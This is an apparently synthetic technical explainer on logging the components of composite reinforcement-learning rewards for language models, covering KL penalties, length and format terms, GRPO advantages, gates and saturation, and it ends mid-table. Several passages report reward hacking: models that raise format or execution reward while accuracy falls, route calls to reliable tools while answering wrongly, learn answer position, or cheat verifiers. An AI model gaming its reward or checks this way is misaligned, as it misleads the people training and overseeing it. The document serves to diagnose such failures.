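# Decomposing composite training rewards into logged components: KL penalties, length and format terms

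## Composite rewards and why their total is not enough

After pretraining, developers usually train large language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a program scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A composite reward is a score that combines several terms, called components, usually as a weighted sum. Typical components measure whether the answer is correct, whether the response follows a required format, how long it is, and how far the model has drifted from its starting point.

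The optimizer needs one number per response, so the training code adds up the components, and the usual reward curve plots the average of that sum over each batch. If the finished model pads its answers or guesses when it should check, this curve cannot show whether training rewarded that habit, because the total can rise for unrelated reasons.

### Policy, reward and update

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given a prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A rollout is one response the policy produces during training.

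Scores come from learned models or from ordinary code. A reward model is a second neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the reward model for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward model was trained to give higher scores to the responses they preferred. A rule-based check is plain code that compares a final answer with the known solution, runs unit tests or looks for required tags. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), reports that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero only on rule-based checks for accuracy and format, and left out learned reward models because a policy can learn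 to exploit them.

Most recipes also keep a reference policy, a fixed or occasionally reset model, often the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved away from it. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ itself writes, it is the average log ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

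The KL penalty discourages the policy from diverging from the reference policy, and its weight is the KL coefficient, β. For a single rollout, code can estimate the divergence by summing the log ratio of the two policies' token probabilities, though other estimators exist. A sum of 4 means the policy gave the response about 55 times the probability that the reference policy gives it, since $e^4 \approx 55$.

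What scales the update is the advantage: how much better a rollout, or a token in it, did than some baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm of the InstructGPT generation, maximizes the following quantity for each token $t$:

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

Here $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability under the policy that wrote the rollout. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. The clip stops this effect once the ratio has moved more than ε from 1 in the favoured direction. PPO takes its baseline from a value model, another network that predicts future reward.

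Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the value model. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares them with one another. If $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group, then

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token of the rollout receives this same advantage, inside the same clipped expression.

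### The general form

Write $r_k$ for the raw value that component $k$ returns and $w_k(s)$ for its weight at training step $s$. The total reward of a rollout is then

$$R = \sum_k w_k(s)\, r_k \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

The product $w_k(s)\,r_k$ is the weighted contribution of component $k$. The weights depend on the step $s$ because a run can change them partway through, as it can the KL coefficient β. In PPO-style training from human feedback, the KL penalty is added to the reward before the code computes advantages. In GRPO as originally defined, the penalty is in the loss instead, so the logged reward does not include it.

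InstructGPT's reward already fits the formula, with a single learned score minus β times the log ratio. Later composite rewards have more terms. *Knowing What to Solve Before How* (2026) trains a mathematical reasoner on four: the outcome, a language model's grade for whether the plan follows from an earlier "preplan", a format check and a style penalty. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) adds up nine. Eight are rule-based checks on the form of the output, and only one, a grade from a language model, concerns its content. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an extra component can create an unintended incentive, and recommends checking the behaviour that a combination produces.

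### Four rollouts

This example uses a group of four rollouts from one prompt, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. Correctness has weight 1, format 0.2 and length −0.5 per 1,000 tokens. The reward also includes the KL penalty, with β = 0.02.

| Rollout | What happened | Correctness | Format | Length | KL | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct, well formatted, 200 tokens, KL 4 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.08 | 1.02 |
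| B | correct, badly formatted, 600 tokens, KL 12 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.24 | 0.46 |
| C | wrong, well formatted, 400 tokens, KL 6 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| D | wrong, badly formatted, hit the limit at 1,000 tokens, KL 18 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.36 | −0.86 |

The mean total is 0.125. If the code divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation, the result is 0.697, and GRPO's advantages are 1.28, 0.48, −0.35 and −1.41. Some code divides by the group size minus one instead, as do the worked numbers for groups of two in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). This would shrink the advantages here to 1.11, 0.42, −0.30 and −1.22. The ranking stays the same, but anyone who recomputes advantages from an old log has to know which divisor the code used.

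B's total of 0.46 could also have come from a correct, well-formatted response of 800 tokens with a KL of 17 (1 + 0.2 − 0.4 − 0.34). Under GRPO, swapping one response for the other would leave every advantage in the group unchanged. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image captioners, proves more generally that summing before normalization maps many combinations of component values to one advantage. Normalization then loses a little more information. With two yes-or-no components and two rollouts, Liu and colleagues find that the pairs of totals (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce the same two advantages, even though a response that satisfies both checks arguably should get a larger advantage than one that satisfies a single check.

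Although the update depends on the components only through their total, anyone studying the run needs more than that total. The update pairs each total with the tokens of the rollout that earned it, and averaging over a batch loses that pairing. In the group above, the well-formatted rollouts A and C average 0.45 and the badly formatted B and D average −0.20, so good formatting went along with an extra 0.65 of reward. The format term accounts for only 0.20 of that difference. Shorter length accounts for another 0.25 and lower KL for the last 0.20, because the well-formatted responses in this group were also shorter and closer to the reference policy. A reader with only the configuration file and the reward curve would guess that good formatting was worth 0.20. With the rollouts and their components, the reader can calculate the full 0.65 and see how much each term contributed.

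### One curve, two opposite runs

Two invented runs show how bad this can get. Both start from the same model and use the weights from the four-rollout example. Each figure is an average over all rollouts at a step.

| Run | Step | Correct | Well formatted | Mean tokens | Mean KL | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% | 50% | 600 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 100 | 55% | 50% | 650 | 2.5 | 0.275 |
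| 1 | 200 | 70% | 50% | 700 | 5 | 0.350 |
| 2 | 0 | 40% | 50% | 600 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 100 | 35% | 75% | 350 | 2.5 | 0.275 |
| 2 | 200 | 30% | 100% | 100 | 5 | 0.350 |

Run 1 produces a model that solves far more problems and writes slightly longer answers. Run 2 produces a model that solves fewer problems than it did at the start, with answers that are perfectly formatted and about a sixth as long. The two runs have matching reward and KL curves. Someone who also charted response length would see that the runs differ, but not that accuracy had fallen in one of them.

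The pattern in run 2 has also appeared in real training runs. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training on one or a few GPUs, rewarded a search agent with a plain sum of five components: overlap of the answer with the correct one, grounding in the retrieved passages, and penalties for too many tool calls, for repeated queries and for malformed calls. Around step 500, the agent's exact-match accuracy on held-out questions averaged about 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50, with grounding near 88%, but exact match had dropped to about 19.9%. The run later collapsed. Verma blames the sum, in which every component counts whether or not the answer is right, and cites as evidence that the collapse recurred after the length limit was doubled. The book's ablations complicate that diagnosis. A later run with an ungated sum declined but did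 not collapse, while a run rewarded only for answer overlap did. Counting every component regardless of correctness looks like a good explanation for the falling accuracy but a weaker one for the collapse.

Liu and colleagues saw a milder version in mathematical reasoning. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward reached its maximum within roughly 100 steps, and correctness dipped as it rose. Under GRPO, correctness began to fall again after about step 400, while the length reward stayed nearly perfect. The sum of two such rewards can rise throughout the first dip in correctness.

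In the extreme case, the reward has no term for the goal. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a chart question-answering model trained only on a format check. Its reward grew 4.7-fold, while its accuracy grew 1.1-fold.

### Awarded, moved, learned

"What did this run optimize for?" can mean what reward the run gave, what changed the weights, or what the model learned. Each of these questions needs different evidence.

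Logs can answer the question about awards completely if they hold the raw values and weights at each step, as the four-rollout table illustrates. How useful that answer is depends on how the reward is divided into components. *SimHack* (2026) studies programming tasks with a deliberate loophole. Its reward gives 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 for code that passes either the real test suite or a weaker check that the model can game, so an honest solution and a hack both earn 3.5. Logging the two components separately would not distinguish them, because a single component covers both the test suite and the weaker check. The experimenters therefore label every sample as a hack, a correct solution or neither, and store the label with the text and the reward. A log of this reward would need separate entries for the two checks, even though the reward formula combines them in one term.

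Total reward also doesn't show how much the model's weights are changing. If all four rollouts in a group score 1.02, their advantages under GRPO are zero, so the reward contributes nothing to the update. Adding a constant to every reward raises the whole curve but leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. The height of such a curve is a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues set theirs by shifting the reward model's scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The weights can also change because of terms outside the reward. The final InstructGPT recipe added a term that raised the likelihood of ordinary pretraining text, which moved the weights at every update but appeared in no reward. The way the loss averages over tokens and the removal of some rollouts from the batch can also affect the weights without appearing in any reward.

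A component's configured weight also doesn't measure its influence. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, points out that components with high variance can dominate the advantage whatever weights the designer chose. Liu and colleagues varied the length weight on a 7-billion-parameter model. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit, and overruns clearly increased on the hardest benchmark only at 0.25.

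*Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) derives a bound on the error introduced by treating each component as a separate training run and adding up the results. The bound grows with the covariance between components and with the mismatch between normalizing each component alone and normalizing their sum. Length and KL move together in the four-rollout group, as they often will when the KL is a sum over tokens, so separate accounting would be least reliable for that pair. Component logs help because they supply the variances and covariances, but they need to be kept with the advantages and the loss settings.

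What a model learned shows in its behaviour on prompts it has not met, and no record of training rewards contains that behaviour. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) demonstrates this with language models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was accurate on every question, but the models came to pursue the position of the answer instead of its content. A perfect log of that run would show correct answers earning reward, as it would if the models had learned the subject. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) states the general problem that policies that all reach the maximum reward on the training prompts may behave very differently, and much less desirably, on other prompts.

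The logs still narrow down the possible explanations. If a behaviour earned less than its alternatives within the same groups, the reward did not favour it. The logs also show which behaviours the reward did not distinguish. For example, if every rewarded answer was option A, a researcher can test whether the model learned to pick A rather than to answer the question.

### Whether a behaviour was paid for

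These distinctions matter most when someone has to work out why a trained model behaves badly. Suppose the model from run 2 reaches users, who complain about curt answers with no working. Its length contribution rose from −0.30 to −0.05. That gain of 0.25 is larger than the 0.15 gain in the total, so the model was rewarded for brevity. The length term is therefore the one to change to get the working back, perhaps by rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct.

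*TIER* (2026) describes a comparable case in agents that chain software tools. When the reward component for well-parsed calls was removed, the model learned to send most queries to a few "safe" tools that ran reliably, and it collected the execution reward while giving wrong answers. Logging execution reward and answer correctness separately makes this pattern immediately visible.

If a run with no length term produces the same curtness, some other component may have happened to favour short responses, just as tidy responses in the four-rollout group earned more than the tidiness term alone gave them. If short and long rollouts earned the same within their groups, the cause may instead lie in parts of training outside the reward, or in the model as it was before the run. If the training rollouts contain no curt answers at all, the run never rewarded one, and the habit would have to come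 from how the model extends its training to new prompts, as with the preference for option A. In that case, changing the training questions would be a better first repair than adjusting the reward weights.

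## Listing the explicit terms: scores, checks, length and format rules

Logging reward components starts with an inventory of every term in the reward, with its formula, range and weight. The inventory has to be based on the formulas, or preferably the code, because the terms' names can be misleading. The "length penalty" in *EchoSonar-R* (2026), a paper on a model that reads heart ultrasounds, penalizes only responses shorter than 400 tokens. The "format reward" in *Beyond Math and Code* (2026), on factual question answering, also includes a penalty for excess length.

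### Three published recipes

Many current recipes build on the simple reward used for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which has an accuracy check and a format check. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral's first reasoning model, keeps both checks and adds a length penalty and a language bonus. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes several training stages, including one based on human preferences, in which a learned judge compares pairs of responses and scores each for helpfulness. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) covers a coding agent that edits files and runs commands.

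| Recipe | Term | Rule | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magistral* | Format | Tags in place, plus a boxed answer or a code block | 0.1, or a total of 0 and no further grading |
| | Correctness | Answer matches the solution, or code passes all 20 sampled tests | 0 or 0.9 |
| | Length | Linear charge just below the length limit | −0.1 to 0 |
| | Language | Problem, thoughts and answer in one language | 0 or 0.1 |
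| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | Helpfulness | Average judge score from comparisons with two other responses | 1 to 5, before a tie-break |
| | Length of reasoning | Position between the shortest and longest in the group | Weight 0.5, averages zero |
| | Length of answer | Same formula, applied to the answer | Weight 0.5, averages zero |
| | Conciseness bonuses | Shortest reasoning and shortest answer, if helpfulness reaches the group's 80th percentile | 0 or 0.5 each |
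| *Composer 2 Technical Report* | Solution quality | Correctness, succinctness, good engineering practice | No weights given |
| | Behaviour | Coding style, communication, poor tool calls | No weights given |
| | Effort | Nonlinear charge on tokens, tool calls and turns | Depends on two curve settings |

Magistral's rewards range from 0 to 1.1. A correct answer in the wrong language gets 1.0, while a wrong answer in the right format and language gets 0.2. Readers can recompute any total from the table if the log contains the response and the two length settings.

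The list of Composer 2's reward terms also needs the date each term was added. Cursor's researchers watched for new behaviors during training and sometimes added a reward to correct them. They mention a model that began leaving long chains of thought in code comments, and one that stopped using any tool except the terminal. A list copied from the configuration at the start of such a run would be out of date by the end.

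Weights can also be nested. *ReasonXL* (2026), on training models to reason in a chosen European language, gives accuracy a weight of 1.0, language 0.2 and format 0.1. The raw format score adds 0.1 for an opening reasoning tag, so that tag is worth 0.01 in the total. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes documents, sorts 34 reward components into 16 panels. Each component has a weight within its panel, and each panel has its own weight. The product of these two weights is what matters for the inventory.

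### Length rules

A linear length penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward for every token. In the four-rollout example, the rate is 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, so removing 100 tokens raises the reward by 0.05 whether the response had 200 tokens or 900. The penalty therefore encourages brevity even in responses that are already short.

A soft penalty near the cutoff charges nothing until a response approaches the limit. Magistral uses this version, where $|y|$ is the response length, $l_{\max}$ the limit and $l_{\text{cache}}$ the width of the warning zone:

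$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le l_{\max} - l_{\text{cache}} \\[4pt] -0.1 \cdot \dfrac{|y| - l_{\max} + l_{\text{cache}}}{l_{\text{cache}}} & l_{\max} - l_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le l_{\max} \\[4pt] -0.1 & |y| > l_{\max} \end{cases}$$

This term rewards finishing in time and does not depend on length below the zone, so it is unlikely to be the cause if a model trained this way gives curt answers to easy questions.

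A triangular reward peaks at a target length. Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, define it for length $\ell$ and target $L$ as

$$R_{\text{len}}(\ell) = \begin{cases} R_{\max}\, \ell / L & 0 \le \ell \le L \\ R_{\max}\left(1 - (\ell - L)/L\right) & L < \ell \le 2L \\ 0 & \ell > 2L \end{cases}$$

Below the target, the policy receives a higher length reward for writing more. At the schedule's final target of 87 tokens, responses of 44 and 130 tokens receive the same length reward, about half the maximum. The logged length reward alone therefore doesn't show whether the responses were too short or too long.

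A group-relative bonus compares each response with others to the same prompt. Nemotron 3 Nano computes

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}, \qquad \text{bonus}_i = \lambda\,(w_i - \bar{w})$$

where $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the shortest and longest lengths in the group, $\bar{w}$ is the group's mean $w$, and $\lambda$ is the weight. NVIDIA's team applies it separately to the reasoning and the answer, because the judge saw only the answer while most of the growth in length came from the reasoning. They report that verbosity fell 30% without a loss of accuracy.

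The table below applies the four formulas to the same four rollouts to show how they differ. The soft penalty starts at 600 tokens, the triangle is centred on 400, and every formula has a scale of 0.5.

| Length rule | A, 200 tokens | C, 400 tokens | B, 600 tokens | D, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear cost | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Soft penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |
| Triangle | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
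| Group-relative | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.28 |

A scores 0.10 higher than C under the linear penalty, the same as C under the soft penalty, and 0.25 lower than C under the triangular term. All four could appear in a configuration file as "length reward, scale 0.5".

The group-relative bonus sums to zero within each group, so a chart of its batch average stays flat at zero even while the bonus is shortening every response. The bonus depends on the rank and relative spacing of lengths within the group, so the penalty per token is not fixed. If the four lengths were 996, 997, 998 and 1,000 tokens, the bonuses would be exactly those in the table, but each extra token would lower the bonus by 200 times as much. To see how strong the incentive was, an auditor needs the shortest and longest length in each group.

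Other rules make long responses progressively cheaper to extend. *FrogNano* (2026), on a small coding agent, subtracts $\alpha \ln(n/N)$ from the reward of a successful attempt that uses $n$ tokens against an allowance of $N$. Each doubling past the allowance costs the same. Composer 2's charge is more general:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1 + kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

With $q = 0$ this is just $x$, a linear penalty, and as $q$ approaches 1 it becomes $\ln(1+kx)/k$. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, going from 0 to 3 units of effort adds 2 to the penalty, as does going from 8 to 15. Cursor reasons that users notice extra effort more on an easy task. The input $x$ is a weighted mix of six counts: thinking tokens, tool-calling tokens, tool-output tokens, final-message tokens, tool calls and turns. Someone who logs only $C(x)$ cannot tell whether the model saved effort by thinking less or by calling fewer tools.

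In some recipes, the weight on length differs between rollouts. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) describes a soft penalty that is weaker on difficult problems and uses a separate fixed factor for incorrect responses. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) applies a penalty of up to 0.25 for length beyond 32,768 tokens, but only if the response's reward is at or below its group's mean. The same long response could therefore be penalized in one group but not in another. One logged weight per training step can't capture these differences, so the log needs to include the weight applied to each rollout.

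### Format rules

The simplest format rule is binary. Magistral's rule requires the response to begin with its one pair of reasoning tags and to put the answer in the expected container. A response that misses any part fails the whole check, so the total is easy to interpret but doesn't show which part failed.

Graded rules give partial credit. For example, Hammoud and colleagues reward a well-formed reasoning block and a well-formed answer block separately. Partial credit helps early in training, when few responses satisfy the whole format, but a model can keep receiving part of the reward without ever producing a complete response.

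*Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (Chawla, Salvi and Baidya, 2026) uses a finer scale for grade-school mathematics. The two opening tags earn 0.2 each and the two closing tags 0.3 each. These add up to 1.0, but a fully correct layout earns 1.5. Any duplicated tag brings the format score to −0.5, which keeps a model from gaming a tag-counting check by repeating tags.

Their reward also has a "present" component, which gives 1.0 for a complete pair of solution tags. A response with those tags but no reasoning tags therefore scores 0.5 under "format" and 1.0 under "present", so the format column shows only a third of the reward for the tags. The inventory should group terms by the behaviour they reward rather than by name.

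When all four components are added up, a well-presented near miss can score higher than a correct answer with no formatting, even though the correctness component has the largest maximum and Chawla and colleagues call it the dominant signal. An answer within 10% of the true value gets 1.5 for correctness, and perfect presentation with more than four calculation steps adds 3.5, for a total of 5.0. A fully correct answer with no tags or step markers gets 4.1.

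A correctness score can also depend on format. In *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, Tarek and Beheshti (2025) train a model on medical multiple-choice questions. Their "binary" reward is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 when both are wrong. The published formula omits the case of a right answer in the wrong format, so a reader cannot recompute the reward for that case without the code. A separate structural penalty applies to responses with too much text before the reasoning tag, so format affects two of the reward's three terms.

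### How terms combine

The weighted sum is the easiest rule to log because the contributions add up to the total. But points from other terms can offset a wrong answer, as with Verma's search agent. Designers counter this with gates, products and limits.

With a gate, one reward component counts only if another passes. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), on teams of search agents, adds an answer score, a format bonus and a tool-use bonus, subtracts a length penalty, and sets the total to 0 if the basic format is invalid. *R3S* (2026), on multilingual reasoning, runs yes-or-no checks for accuracy, language, repetition and format. The reward is 1 if all four pass, 0.1 if only accuracy fails, and 0 for the remaining 14 of the 16 possible outcomes.

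A product multiplies scores, so that a low value on one reduces the credit for another. The total reward in *StructReward* (2026), on multimodal reasoning, is

$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}} R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

Here $R_{\text{right}}$ indicates whether the final answer is correct, $R_{\text{rule}}$ measures agreement with reference reasoning steps, and $R_{\text{cons}}$ indicates whether the last step agrees with the answer. A response that scores 1 on everything gets a reward of 1.2125. If its final answer were wrong and the other scores stayed the same, its reward would be 0.10. Correctness therefore adds 1.1125 to this response's reward, more than four times its listed weight of 0.25.

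When a reward multiplies its terms, its average also can't be reconstructed from the averages of those terms. For example, suppose two scores are each 1 on half the rollouts and 0 on the rest. Their product averages 0.5 if they are 1 on the same rollouts, but 0 if they are 1 on opposite rollouts. Telling these cases apart requires records of the scores for each rollout.

Clipping puts a floor or ceiling on a term or on the total. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) adds scores for length, varied vocabulary and punctuation, subtracts 0.3 from very short outputs, and raises any total below 0.01 to 0.01. An empty output's components sum to −0.3, but the floor raises its reward to 0.01. The residual (the logged total minus the sum of the logged contributions) is then 0.31, which someone who didn't know about the floor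 might mistake for a missing component.

Some rules replace the reward. In the tool-use runs on Nemotron 3.5 Super, an attempt to reach the environment's backend sets the reward to −0.25, regardless of the task score. The log needs to record that the override was applied, or the task scores will appear to have no effect on the reward in the rollouts where something went wrong.

The rule for combining scores matters more on some tasks than on others. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses a program that verifies answers and a discriminator, a learned model that can spot hacked solutions, and compares adding their scores with multiplying them. The results were similar on bug fixing. On a coding task built on the number game Countdown, where cheating the verifier is easy to learn, adding the scores still gave hacked solutions a positive reward, while multiplying them drove that reward to zero.

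Strict gates can also give different failures the same score. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) tests several ways of rewarding programs that are both correct and fast. In the "collapsed" version, a correct but slow program can receive the same −1 as a broken one. That may be a reasonable training choice, but it means the two failures can't be told apart from the total.

### Crediting a gated term

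Unlike a component in a weighted sum, a gated or multiplied component has no contribution of its own. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and good formatting adds 0.2 only if the answer is correct. The reward is then $R = c + 0.2\,cf$, where $c$ and $f$ are 1 if the correctness and format checks pass, respectively, and 0 otherwise.

| | Badly formatted | Well formatted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |
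| Correct | 1.0 | 1.2 |

A wrong, badly formatted response can be fixed in two steps. If the answer is fixed first, the reward rises by 1.0, and fixing the format then adds 0.2. If the format is fixed first, the reward doesn't change, and fixing the answer then adds the full 1.2. Both calculations are valid, so whether the 0.2 is attributed to formatting or correctness depends on the order of the fixes.

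Removing one property at a time doesn't settle the split either. A correct, well-formatted response loses 1.2 if its answer becomes wrong and 0.2 if its formatting breaks, so the losses total 1.4 even though the response earned only 1.2. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages over every order of adding the components and would give each one half of the disputed 0.2. The shares then sum to 1.2, but the even split is a convention rather than something found in the run.

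The gate also makes the average reward for good formatting change with accuracy during training, even though the configured weight stays fixed. A policy that answers correctly with probability $p$ gains an average of $0.2p$ by formatting a response well, which is 0.02 at 10% accuracy and 0.18 at 90%. If 80% of responses are well formatted regardless of correctness, the average logged format reward rises from 0.08 to 0.12 as accuracy goes from 50% to 75%, a 50% increase with no change in formatting.

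*CAS* (2026), a paper on search agents, has a more confusing reward. A correct answer earns 1. The format term subtracts 0.2 from a correct answer with invalid formatting and adds 0.2 to a wrong answer with valid formatting. A wrong answer with invalid formatting can still earn 0.1 if it marks where the answer is. Without that 0.1 credit, the possible totals are 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, the same as those from a weighted sum with 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for format.

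The optimizer would therefore behave the same under either description, but the component charts would look different. If every response is validly formatted and accuracy rises from 30% to 80%, the average format term as CAS defines it falls from 0.14 to 0.04, while under the weighted sum it stays at 0.20. An auditor seeing the falling curve might conclude that the model was getting worse at formatting.

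Logging each gate's inputs and whether it opened, along with the resulting reward, solves this problem. In the four-rollout group, rollout C is well formatted but wrong. Under the gated rule, its format reward is 0, the same as for the badly formatted B and D. The result of the format check distinguishes C from B and D, and an auditor can use it to recompute the reward under any crediting convention.

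The record should also distinguish a check that failed from one that never ran. Magistral stops grading a response that fails the format check, so that response has no correctness result. If the logging code records the missing result as 0, early progress in formatting looks like progress in mathematics. Suppose 60% of responses contain the right answer throughout training, but the share with valid formatting rises from 50% to 100%. If formatting and correctness are unrelated, logged accuracy rises from 30% to 60%.

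A gate and a penalty can both lower the reward for the same fault. In OCRia-1, a length gate reduces seven content scores when the output is far too long, too short or repetitive, and a separate length penalty lowers the reward for overlong outputs again. The penalty column therefore understates how much reward overlong outputs lose. For short outputs, the designers use only the gate because they found that a penalty could make an empty output score higher than one with half the page. Computing the totals for degenerate responses before training begins is a useful way to catch such problems.

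### Saturation

A component saturates when almost every rollout gets the same value from it. Format checks usually saturate first. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) splits total reward into components for several reward designs. In all of them, format and syntax scores rose quickly and levelled off early, while the score from running the code stayed low and noisy.

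Suppose the format term has a weight of 0.2 and 99% of rollouts pass the format check. Its average contribution is 0.198, which may make it one of the largest terms on a chart. But GRPO's advantages don't change when every rollout in a group gets the same format reward. If failures are independent, every rollout passes in 96% of groups of four and 85% of groups of sixteen, so the format term has no influence on the update in those groups.

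The format term can matter a great deal in the remaining groups. If four correct rollouts have equal length and KL but one is badly formatted, their totals before the length and KL terms are 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.0, and GRPO's advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the format weight, so a weight of 0.02 would give the same advantages. Cursor's researchers say they don't divide by the standard deviation because doing so hugely amplifies small differences in behaviour when every rollout is equally correct.

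*When Rewards Disagree* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for training video models that handles saturation by dropping any reward component whose spread within a group falls below a threshold, then choosing weights for the rest. Some configured terms may therefore not be used in a given group, so the log has to record which components were kept.

A saturated term may still have shaped the model. The format check had most of its influence while the pass rate was climbing, and it still discourages the occasional failure. For each component, a log should therefore record both the average and the spread within groups over the whole run, because a final snapshot would miss a strong early influence.

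### Where a term can enter

The following checklist covers the reward function and the other places in the training code and the prompt where an incentive can enter.

| Place | Example | What to add to the inventory |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Magistral's format, correctness, length and language terms | Formula, range, weight, gates, limits and dates of any change |
| Advantage | *Beyond Math and Code* gives each sentence its own reward, so tokens in one response can have different advantages | Any reward attached to part of a response, and any weighting or normalization by component |
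| Loss | GRPO's KL penalty; Chawla and colleagues also reduce the weight of tokens that follow uncertain passages, but only in rollouts with negative advantages | Every added loss term and every token weight |
| Batch selection | FrogNano drops groups whose task rewards are all equal, before considering length | The rule, and whether it uses the task reward or the total |
| System prompt | Hammoud and colleagues tell the model to use exactly a given number of tokens | The full text at every step, including inserted values |

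The batch selection rule can determine which groups a length penalty affects. FrogNano drops a group if every rollout solves the task, even when some solutions are much longer than others, so the penalty never acts on problems the model always solves. Magistral instead removes groups with zero advantage, so an all-correct group with different length penalties would stay in the batch and train the model to write shorter solutions.

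The prompt matters because it changes which responses the reward compares. Magistral's system prompt specifies the format and language that its reward also checks, and includes the instruction to be "as casual and as long as you want" while thinking. Mistral's researchers found that this phrase made the model's outputs more varied and improved exploration. A model trained under that prompt may write long, informal reasoning even if no length or style term rewards it.

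## Finding where the KL penalty acts and how strongly

The KL penalty can be part of the reward, as in InstructGPT, or part of the loss, as in GRPO. Its placement determines whether it appears in the reward curve and how strongly it pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. In one arrangement it has no systematic pull, even though the dashboard shows a penalty at every step. The β in a configuration file is not enough to determine any of this. The first step is to find the right KL, because training dashboards use that name for three different quantities.

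### Three quantities called KL

Each of the three compares two probabilities for the same sampled token. Suppose the reference policy assigns a token a probability of 0.25. The software that generates rollouts assigns it 0.47, and the training software, running the same weights, assigns it 0.48. After a few updates, the policy assigns it 0.50.

| Comparison | Log ratio | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
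| Current policy (0.50) against reference policy (0.25) | 0.693 | Drift from the reference policy |
| Current policy (0.50) against policy before the updates (0.48) | 0.041 | Movement since the rollouts were sampled |
| Training engine (0.48) against sampling engine (0.47) | 0.021 | Numerical disagreement between two programs |

The KL penalty applies only to drift from the reference policy. The second quantity exists because training code often splits one large batch of rollouts into several updates, so the policy has already changed by the later updates. The third exists because developers optimize the sampling engine for speed, so its arithmetic differs slightly from the trainer's.

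A single metric can also combine movement and engine mismatch. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the report on a large open model, describes a rule that compares the sampling engine's probabilities directly with the current policy's, so the difference includes both (0.062 for this token, ignoring the sign). The rule masks a rollout if its average difference passes a threshold and its advantage is negative. This KL can therefore affect what the model learns, but it isn't a penalty and has no β.

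The name of a KL metric is not a reliable way to tell which policies it compares. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) plot a "PPO-KL" that they describe as drift from the reference policy, although in PPO the KL usually compares the policy before and after an update. It is safer to check which two sets of log probabilities the code subtracts.

### Two estimators

An exact KL would require a sum over every possible response, so code estimates it from the sampled tokens. With $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for a token, the two usual estimators are

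$$K1 = \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = -\log r, \qquad K3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

Here is a model with only three possible next tokens:

| Next token | Policy | Reference | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| "no" | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.693 | 0.307 |
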